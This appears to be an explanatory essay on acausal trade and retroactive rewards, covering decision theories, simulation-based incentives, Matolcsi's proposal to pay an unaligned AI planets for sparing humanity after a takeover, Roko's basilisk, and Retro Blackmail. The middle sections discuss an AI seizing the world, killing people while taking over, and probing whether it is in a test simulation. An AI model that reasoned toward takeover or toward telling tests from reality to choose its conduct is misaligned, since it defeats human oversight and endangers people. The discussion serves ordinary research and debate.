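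The experiment used a deliberately simple environment, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* cautions that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training, or that developers could override it. Still, the result counts against the idea that capable systems will converge on one theory simply because it is correct. A rewarder's theory may depend on how it learned to deal with others, which Ana has little way of predicting.

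Agreement between models can also be hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Random answers would match about 34% of the time. One question asks whether someone about to face the transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask so that she can't see the money. Buying it would be the same kind of wilful ignorance that EDT recommended to Ben. Two models might agree on this question because they reason alike or because they remember the same explanation. Under updateless EDT, a rewarder could treat either kind of similarity as evidence, but under FDT, it matters whether the two are doing the same reasoning.

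Even if every future rewarder followed FDT, they could still refuse to pay because Ana's choice had not depended on them.

### The assumptions behind the incentive

The table lists each assumption and what happens to the incentive if it is false. It covers only payments that a rewarder makes for the sake of the incentive, since a grateful rewarder may pay under any theory.

| Assumption | Effect on the incentive if it is false | Theories under which this matters |
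|---|---|---|
| The rewarder judges its policy as it looked before the help, or bound itself in advance | Nil, apart from any weak reason to pay that EDT finds in the choices of distant rewarders | CDT and ordinary EDT |
| The actor's estimate varies with the rewarder's policy | Nil if it does not vary at all; weak if it varies slightly, though paying may still be worthwhile at high stakes | FDT, UDT, updateless EDT and updateless CDT |
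| The rewarder's policy can be a cause of the actor's estimate | Nil under updateless CDT; it may survive under the others | Updateless CDT |
| The actor's estimate depends on the rewarder's reasoning, not just on a trait they share | Nil under FDT; weak under updateless EDT, or nil if the rewarder already knows it has the trait | FDT and updateless EDT |
| Some actors would not help without a reward | Nil if everyone would help anyway; weak if nearly everyone would | All updateless theories |
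| Future rewarders hold a theory that favours paying | Nil if none do; weak if only a few do | Any theory the actor holds |
| The rewarder can tell who helped | Nil if it cannot tell at all; weak if it often makes mistakes | All |
| The reward would matter to the actor | Nil if even certain payment would not make up for the cost; weak if she will be nearly as well off without it | All |
| A civilisation able to pay will exist | Nil if there is no chance of one; weak if it is unlikely | All |

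## Simulating the past in order to reward it

In the retirement thread, Habryka expected to spend some of his future resources on ancestor simulations. An ancestor simulation is a computer re-creation of past people and their surroundings, detailed enough that the simulated people think and act as the originals did. A later civilisation could run one to find out who helped, or to give people alive today reason to suspect they are already inside a simulation that rewards helpers.

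The civilisation could learn more about who helped by simulating the past, but this changes little for Ana, whose reasons for helping stay the same. If every record of her act has vanished, re-running her century might reveal what she did. The civilisation could also re-run her decision in a world where nobody would ever pay, to see whether she would have helped for nothing. Habryka thought there would be other ways to work out who was responsible if exact simulations turned out to be a bad idea.

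Making her unsure whether she is in a simulation has a stronger effect. If she is in one, helping causes the simulators to reward her, so she has an ordinary reason to help.

### What Ana should do if she might be in a simulation

Let s be Ana's probability that she is in a simulation that pays 100 for helping, and suppose nobody will pay her if she is outside it. Under CDT, helping is worth

100s − 40

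so she should help when s is above 0.4.

This assumes that helping costs her 40 wherever she is, and that she values what happens to her inside a simulation as much as what happens outside. If the simulators refunded the 40, she would lose it only outside, and the threshold would fall to about 0.29. If she instead cared half as much about gains and losses inside as outside, the threshold would rise to about 0.57. If she cared only about the world outside, she would not help at any value of s.

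Suspecting a simulation can weaken her other motives for helping. Suppose she values the good she does for others at 50, and so would help without a reward. If the people she helps inside a simulation don't matter to her, she would stop helping without a reward once s passed 0.2. The reward has to offset this lost motivation before it can make her more motivated than she was to begin with.

Her value of s depends on how many simulations she expects. Suppose there is a chance w that a civilisation like hers survives and runs n simulations of her decision, all of which pay. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the Anas in all such civilisations, original or simulated, then

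s = wn/(1 + wn)

This passes 0.4 when wn is above two thirds. If w is 10%, the civilisation has to run seven simulations and pay out 700 in total. If it could pay the original Ana directly, an unpromised reward of just over 400 would motivate her just as well at the same 10% chance. Simulating costs more because each simulated Ana also loses 40 by helping. It makes sense mainly if the original will be dead before anyone can pay her, or if one very large payment would be worth little more to her than a small one.

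### Why the civilisation would run it

The original Ana made her choice long ago, with whatever value of s she had then, and no later simulation can raise s. A civilisation that follows CDT would therefore not simulate her in order to reward her. Even if it simulated her for some other purpose, it would be in Ben's position once the simulated Ana had helped.

An updateless civilisation could have a reason to run the simulations, but the incentive still requires Ana's value for s to depend on whether such civilisations run them. For example, if she would put s at 0.45 when they do and 0.35 when they don't, their policy determines whether she helps.

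### Ten planets for sparing humanity

Matolcsi (2024) worked out a detailed scheme of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. His exchange with Dai about a child's vow to buy action figures arose from this proposal. In the scheme, the actor is an AI that has taken over the world, and the helpful act is leaving people alive.

He imagines a future in which humanity safely builds a superintelligence and settles much of the universe. Humanity's descendants then simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over one of these simulated societies, the descendants watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people otherwise unharmed, and change its code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever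 enough to find out whether its world is real, and investigating first counts as a refusal.

| What the AI does in the simulation | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves humanity alive and free | 10 real planets, less a deduction in proportion to how many people it kills while taking over |
| Leaves only some people alive, in freedom | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs copies of their minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the copies have experiences like those of physical people |
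| Leaves humanity alive and also makes improvements to Earth that Matolcsi would approve of and its inhabitants would accept | 10 further planets |
| Harms people needlessly or tests whether it is in a simulation | At best, a server to run on |

An AI that maximizes paperclips loses one planet by sparing the real Earth and gains ten by sparing a simulated one, which is itself worth nothing to it. If s is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare people when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above one eleventh (about 9%). For the two-planet rewards, the threshold is one third.

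Matolcsi thought people could ask for more from an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. The simulators would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human values. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly.

Unlike in Ben's case, the civilisation that pays is one where no hostile AI took over. It pays to protect people in worlds where one did, much as the agent in counterfactual mugging pays for a benefit it could have received only if the coin had landed differently. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, since ten planets could hold more happy lives than one. He would still pay because he does not want AIs to kill his friends and their children.

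### Whether survivors could afford it

The AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing humanity. The quickest way to spread through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe and, allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory first, puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. A reward of one part in ten million would again be ten times the loss, so the threshold would still be one eleventh.

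Habryka added that the delay gives someone else another year to build a rival AI. The payment would also probably not prevent killing during the takeover itself. Matolcsi concedes that an AI racing to win would accept a smaller reward if using nuclear weapons made victory more likely.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches, and the branches where humanity succeeds would have to give up resources for those where it fails. Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough. If a doomed branch was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, he argued, the survivors could not get it a single star by trading everything they owned. Matolcsi replied that if success were this unlikely, Soares's own work on AI would make almost no difference, and he would do better to buy bed nets against malaria. Soares answered that he does not know whether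 Earth is doomed, and that his work matters in the worlds where it isn't.

The civilisations giving the reward also don't need to share our recent history. Matolcsi would include any civilisation similar enough to ours that people there would think of the same proposal. But as Soares pointed out, the more distant these civilisations are, the more failed civilisations they have to rescue. It is therefore very uncertain how much any of them could devote to Earth.

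### Telling a simulation from reality

Matolcsi thinks a young AI could hardly rule out that it is in a simulation, because the simulators could tamper with its sensors and even its thoughts. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could use physical planets surrounded by fake stars.

Soares objected that the simulators wouldn't know which hostile AIs really arise. They would have to choose among an enormous number of plausible histories, and might almost never pick the right one. But the AI only has to be unable to tell whether physics produced its world or simulators invented it, so the simulation doesn't need an exact copy of the AI. Soares gave up much of his objection after discussing it privately with Matolcsi. He suggested that simulators could also wait until nearby aliens were about to build a hostile AI and make their offer to that AI. He still thought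 it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented history.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who otherwise liked the proposal, raised a more serious problem for the incentive. The AI makes most of its sacrifice during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations will do. If it isn't, their policy would not affect its behaviour, and they would know this, so they would have no reason to reward it. He thought a binding commitment by humanity might help.

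Matolcsi wrote his proposal partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some people intend to reward it. This could raise the AI's estimate of the chance of a reward, but the AI would read the same proposal even if the later civilisation were going to refuse. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that the AI would put the chance at 50% and spare people on that basis. If the AI's estimate would be 50% whatever the civilisation did, the people in its power would be safe, but the civilisation could keep its planets, just as Soares's paperclip-making AI kept the universe.

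The AI might also never consider the offer. Rolf Nelson proposed a forerunner of the scheme in 2007, and his blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) listed ways it could fail. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or it might not weigh evidence as an ideal reasoner would. Most people in Ana's position have probably never considered whether a simulator will reward them, so for them s is effectively zero.

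### Competing simulators

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could simulate many young AIs that ignore humanity and do well, so that its own younger self would have thought it was probably one of them. If humanity had little chance of winning, the AI could put more resources into simulations than humanity could. Bushnaq concluded that humanity would get a share roughly in line with its chance of winning, however many simulations either side ran, and that this might get it one year of survival instead of a billion years.

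Simulations that pay nothing would not be enough to cancel the offer. Let r be the probability that the AI is outside any simulation. Sparing Earth is worthwhile when 10s is greater than r, and simulations in which its choice has no consequences reduce s and r in the same proportion. To change its decision, a rival has to reward it for refusing. If t is the probability that it is in a simulation that pays k planets for this, the condition for sparing Earth becomes

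10s > r + kt

A paperclip-maker cannot bribe its younger copies in this way, because the planets would become paperclips whether or not it gave them away. It could offer survival to copies that mainly want to survive, but Matolcsi does not know how to reason about that case. AIs with other goals could also make offers. Soares imagined one that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if another AI turned one planet into staples. Matolcsi expects humanity to outbid most of these AIs for Earth, since few would be especially interested in it.

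Ana's problem is harder because she has to guess what her simulators want. Matolcsi thinks an AI could reasonably guess that human descendants want it to spare people, but he has no similar guess about what simulators want from humans, beyond ordinary morality. One commenter suggested that people should be kind to crows, in case the simulators are descended from them. Matolcsi replied that no crow had ever wished for such a bargain. If Ana thinks there is a probability t that simulators would give her 100 for not helping, helping is worth 100(s − t) − 40 more than staying at home. Even at s = 0.5, she should stay at home if t is above 0.1.

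### Arguments in place of simulations

Several critics thought the simulations were unnecessary. Habryka called them mostly a distraction from the underlying trade between worlds, and Soares thought their number made no difference. Greenblatt argued that for AIs that follow EDT or UDT and value each extra planet about equally, an accurate prediction of what they would do is enough. One prediction and a reward of ten million planets would then motivate an AI as much as a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each. Matolcsi wanted to keep the simulations in case the AI reasons more like a follower of CDT, and he expected running them to take few resources compared with the rewards.

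If two civilisations try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, argues that it takes much less computation for each to write out an argument about the other, because an argument can refer to itself and still finish.

The FairBots cooperated in this way with the help of Löb's theorem, but Critch prefers a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both sides cooperate, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose both sides provably follow the rule

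□(□x → x) → x

so they cooperate if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. Whenever x is true, "□x → x" is true as well, so a proof of x can be turned into a proof of "□x → x". By the rule, this leads to x. That establishes "□x → x" itself, so both sides can prove it, and the rule then tells them to cooperate.

A reader of Critch's essay replied that searching for proofs is usually impractical, and that nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond simple games. Another reader expected civilisations to use some simulations as well, since they could replace the innermost ones with rough summaries. Critch does not claim that AIs would automatically discover or keep such agreements.

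Like ECL, this approach needs no simulated people, but it would remove Ana's causal reason to help. If civilisations only reasoned about her, s would be zero, and she would again have to judge whether anyone will reward the original Ana.

### The people inside

A participant in the retirement thread asked Habryka whether it would be ethical to re-create the past in enough detail that the people in it would be conscious, since they would suffer as the originals did. Habryka thought it was fine to simulate people who suffer a bit if this helps improve the long-term future. He was not fully confident, and said he would be much smarter and wiser before he had to decide.

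His answer is more plausible if the simulation contains little suffering than if it reproduces history accurately. A simulation of Ana's decision may have to include many people who gain nothing from her reward, and seven simulations would repeat their suffering seven times. Postponing the decision whether to run the simulations also weakens the incentive, because Ana has to allow for the chance that wiser people will decide against it.

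Matolcsi proposed a stricter rule: everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the simulations with unconscious imitations of people, or with willing actors from outside. If that would let the AI discover it was in a simulation, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

Unconscious imitations would work in his scheme because the AI is the one being tested. He accepts that the simulated AI may have to be conscious, since otherwise a conscious AI in the real world would know it was not in a simulation. Likewise, Ana could set s to zero if she knew that simulators never create conscious people and was sure that she was conscious. A commenter objected that an unconscious imitation would be just as convinced of its own consciousness, so her conviction would prove nothing.

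Matolcsi's rule also has a gap that he could not close. An AI so miserable that it could never be glad to exist might conclude that decent simulators would not have created it, and that its world must be real. A person whose life is terrible could reason the same way unless she expected a good afterlife. The people who would have to suffer most to help might therefore be the hardest to motivate with a simulated reward.

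## Rewards compared with threats

A later party could punish people who didn't help instead of rewarding those who did. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the LessWrong user Roko posted in 2010.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their spare income to reducing it. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong forum's own account, he was arguing against building an AI that reasons like a utilitarian about what humanity would ideally want. He thought the punishment would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

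A basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered his argument, because they could better predict what it would do. Supposedly, then, merely reading the argument would put someone in danger.

The forum's account reconstructs the argument using two agents, the second of whom will not exist until the first has made her choice. The first agent knows the second's code exactly, so she can see that it will treat her well if she leaves it a large sum of money and badly if she doesn't. This gives her a reason to leave the money.

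The first problem is that an AI following CDT would not carry out the punishment, for the same reason that it would not give a retroactive reward. A logical decision theory might give the AI a reason to punish, but only if people's choices had depended on its policy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He added that the AI would rather have people believe in the punishment than spend resources carrying it out. If people cannot tell whether the AI would follow through, it has no reason to do so, as with Soares's paperclip-making AI.

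A policy of ignoring such threats would be better even for someone who could predict the AI, because the AI would then have no reason to make them. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI willing to torture people could not count as friendly, because torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values.

Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, so many outsiders concluded that the forum's users believed the argument. He later explained that he had thought Roko was obviously wrong but feared that somebody might find a version that worked. A later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, accepts that the consensus is against the basilisk but finds the usual reasons inconclusive. LessWrong concedes that nobody has proved that followers of LDT can always resist blackmail. But the objection about tracking does not depend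 on such a proof, because it concerns what people can know about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

### The same argument with a reward

On 21 November 2014, the webcomic xkcd published *AI-Box Experiment*, which mentioned the basilisk. In the LessWrong discussion *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user proposed replacing the story's threat with a reward, so that people who do what the future AI wants will benefit once it exists. Another replied that this would be indistinguishable from religion.

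A user called FiftyTwo asked why the AI would reward people after they had helped. TobyBartels answered that if people had good reason to expect a reward, they would help, which would benefit the AI. They would have good reason only if the AI really would reward them, so TobyBartels concluded that it would.

Ana faces this same circularity when she reasons about distant rewarders. An outcome with neither help nor repayment is just as consistent as one with both. An AI that only looked generous could also get the help and then withhold the reward.

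DanArmak wondered why anyone called this acausal, since people who buy shares in a company that builds an AI also expect to profit later. JoshuaFox replied that shareholders can rely on the legal system, whereas an AI that does not exist yet cannot commit itself to anything. He added that an AI friendly to all humanity might share its resources equally instead of favouring those who helped.

DanArmak then suggested that people could design an AI to reward its builders. They could also design one to punish everyone else, but their reason for doing so is less clear. DanArmak thought someone might do it out of fear that another person would build such an AI first, but saw no strong reason to expect that. An AI that rewards its builders can attract them without this fear.

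Another user, named bogus, argued that an AI has to spend resources on either kind of incentive, so it might as well choose rewards, and people would prefer to deal with an AI that did. Jiro expected a mixture of rewards and punishments to work best. Which approach takes fewer resources depends on how many people help, because an AI would spend them on rewarding those who help or on harming those who don't.

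Suppose each act of help is worth 1,000, each reward costs 100 and each punishment costs 50. If one person in 1,000 would help anyway and either incentive would persuade one more, rewards cost 200 and punishing the other 998 people costs 49,900. If 998 would help anyway and one more is again persuaded, rewards cost 99,900 and punishing the one remaining person costs 50. Few people today do anything for the sake of the far future, so a civilisation that cared about the expense would usually do better with rewards. Roko's AI would reduce its costs by punishing only people who had known about the risk.

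### Why Ana should treat them differently

Suppose Carl, like Ben, would gain 1,000 from Ana's help. He offers no reward, but he can later harm her by 100 at a loss of 50 to himself. Assume that Ben and Carl choose their policies knowing how Ana responds to offers and threats, and that she can tell which policies they chose.

| Ana's policy | The later party's best policy | Ana | Later party |
|---|---|---|---|
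| Help if Ben will pay | Ben pays if she helps | +60 | +900 |
| Ignore offers | Ben never pays | 0 | 0 |
| Give in to threats | Carl punishes if she does not help | −40 | +1,000 |
| Ignore threats | Carl never punishes | 0 | 0 |

Ben's offer and Carl's threat are alike in that each man needs Ana's choice to depend on his policy, and each would save money by not following through. But Ana gains 60 by responding to offers and loses 40 by responding to threats. She therefore has reason to learn about Ben and to let him see that she responds to offers, but she would rather know nothing about Carl.

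This makes a threat from the far future even weaker than a reward. A later civilisation may be able to tell from Ana's records that she ignores threats. She knows almost nothing about the civilisation and has no reason to find out whether it would punish her.

Yudkowsky told Roko that there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved it. The policy is also less safe than it looks in the table, because Carl may not know who he is dealing with.

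If Carl cannot tell who would give in, he can commit himself to punishing everyone who refuses. Jiro argued that an AI could gain from such a commitment even though it would sometimes have to carry out a useless punishment. With a share g of people giving in, Carl expects

1,000g − 50(1 − g)

which is positive when g is above about 4.8%. Ana's refusal then fails to protect her, and she loses 100 instead of 40. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a woman can spend $500 to destroy another person's $10,000 and demands $1,000 for not doing so. By the same calculation, she would need more than a third of her victims to pay.

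Ana should therefore ignore threats only if doing so lowers the chance of a threat by more than 60%. Otherwise, she loses less by giving in. Jiro doubted that most people could commit themselves to refusing, but thought that people who never think the argument through have in effect done so.

Once someone has made a threat, the causal argument for giving in is the same as the argument for keeping Ben's 100. Schwarz describes a case in which Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald exposes the blackmail, both suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. She would leave him alone if he were irrational enough to expose her.

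Under Gauthier's later test, Ben should pay but Carl should not carry out his threat, because punishing Ana for refusing leaves Carl with −50, and he would have had 0 without his policy. Under UDT, however, Carl should punish Ana if he cannot tell people apart and enough of them give in, because the policy of punishing then looks best in advance.

### Retro Blackmail

A CDT agent can see the value of ignoring threats and commit to ignoring them. Soares and Fallenstein designed a case called Retro Blackmail to show why the agent may commit too late.

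In a simpler case, a researcher has the code of a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market, and can predict perfectly what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI that follows CDT pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If he had not yet stolen the code, the AI would bind itself to refuse, because doing so would change the code he finds.

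In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI then gets a chance to bind itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and uses the copy to predict whether the AI will take it.

| | The copy would bind itself | The copy would not bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| The AI binds itself | No virus, no loss | Virus, AI refuses and loses $150 million |
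| The AI does not bind itself | No virus, no loss | Virus, AI pays $100 million |

Under CDT, the AI's decision does not affect the copy. If the copy would bind itself, the AI is safe either way, but if it would not, binding costs the AI an extra $50 million. The AI therefore does not bind itself, and neither does the copy, which reasons the same way. The researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. An AI that was certain the copy would stay unbound would even pay $49 million to avoid being bound by someone else.

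Only two of the four outcomes can occur, because the AI and the copy run the same code. Either both bind themselves and the AI loses nothing, or neither does and the AI loses $100 million. An AI using FDT or UDT takes this into account and binds itself. Soares and Fallenstein note that updateless CDT refuses to pay in the simpler case but pays in Retro Blackmail.

The AI also cannot avoid the problem by acting sooner. The researcher has its original code, so under CDT, even a commitment made in its first moments comes too late to affect his prediction.

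The same thing can happen with a reward. Suppose Ana uses an old copy of Ben's code to predict whether he will bind himself to pay her. If the copy would bind itself, she helps, and Ben can save 100 by not binding himself. If it would not, she stays at home, and Ben gains nothing by binding himself. Under CDT, he therefore has no reason to do so, and he ends up with nothing instead of 900.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher reads the victim's code, whereas here Ana reads the rewarder's. In both cases, the agent whose code is read loses because someone predicted its behavior from an earlier version of it. This is easier to imagine for software than for people, since nobody has a copy of Ben's mind from before he thought about rewards.

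### Telling an offer from a threat

To accept offers and ignore threats, Ana has to tell them apart. "I will pay you 100 if you help" also means that she will not get the 100 if she doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that any such proposal can be a threat or an offer, depending on the baseline one compares it with. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

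*Coercive Offers* discusses a test that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let a be how good things are for the recipient if she does what the proposer wants, b how good they are if she doesn't, and n how good they would have been without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if

a > b = n

and a threat if

n > a > b

Ben's policy gives a = 60, b = 0 and n = 0, so it is an offer. Carl's gives a = −40, b = −100 and n = 0, so it is a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects to the first condition because it rules out offers so unattractive that the recipient does better by declining them.

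Working out n is harder. Suppose a future civilisation would normally give everyone now alive 100, as JoshuaFox's friendly AI might, but adopts a policy of giving it only to people who helped. Ana ends with 60 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, as she would with Ben. But without the policy she would have had 100, so n is 100 and the policy is a threat. Although the civilisation never harms her, withholding the reward works as a penalty. Governments do something similar when they make a state's highway funding depend on its passing an unrelated law.

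If Ana ignored the policy and the civilisation knew she would, it might go back to giving her 100. If it would otherwise have given her nothing, she would lose the 60 and gain nothing by ignoring the policy. To choose well, she would have to know what a civilisation she cannot observe would have done if incentives had no effect on her.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* questions why this default should matter, since it cannot be what happens after the bargaining. But without some default, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, so a man could present not blowing up someone's car as a gift.

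Philosophers have proposed several baselines. Robert Nozick used the normal or expected course of events, but noticed that "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day promises to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Alan Wertheimer asked whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate her rights.

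Expectations can also make an offer look like a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

For Ana's purposes, the predictive baseline seems more useful, because ignoring a proposal protects her only if doing so changes what the other party does. But as the slave owner example shows, someone who wants his threats to pass as offers can make a habit of harming people and then demand something in return for stopping. A moral baseline removes this advantage, but Ana and a distant civilisation would have to agree on what she is entitled to.

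Yudkowsky has suggested a response that depends less on the labels. Suppose two people can divide $10 only if they agree, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more.

Ana could treat Ben the same way. Her help creates a total gain of 960, and an even split would give each 480. If Ben pays only 100, he keeps 900, so she would help with a probability just below 480/900, or about 53%. This gives him a reason to pay more, whereas if he knew she would help for anything above 40, he could pay her 41. But to calculate the gain from an agreement, she still has to decide what each would have had without one.
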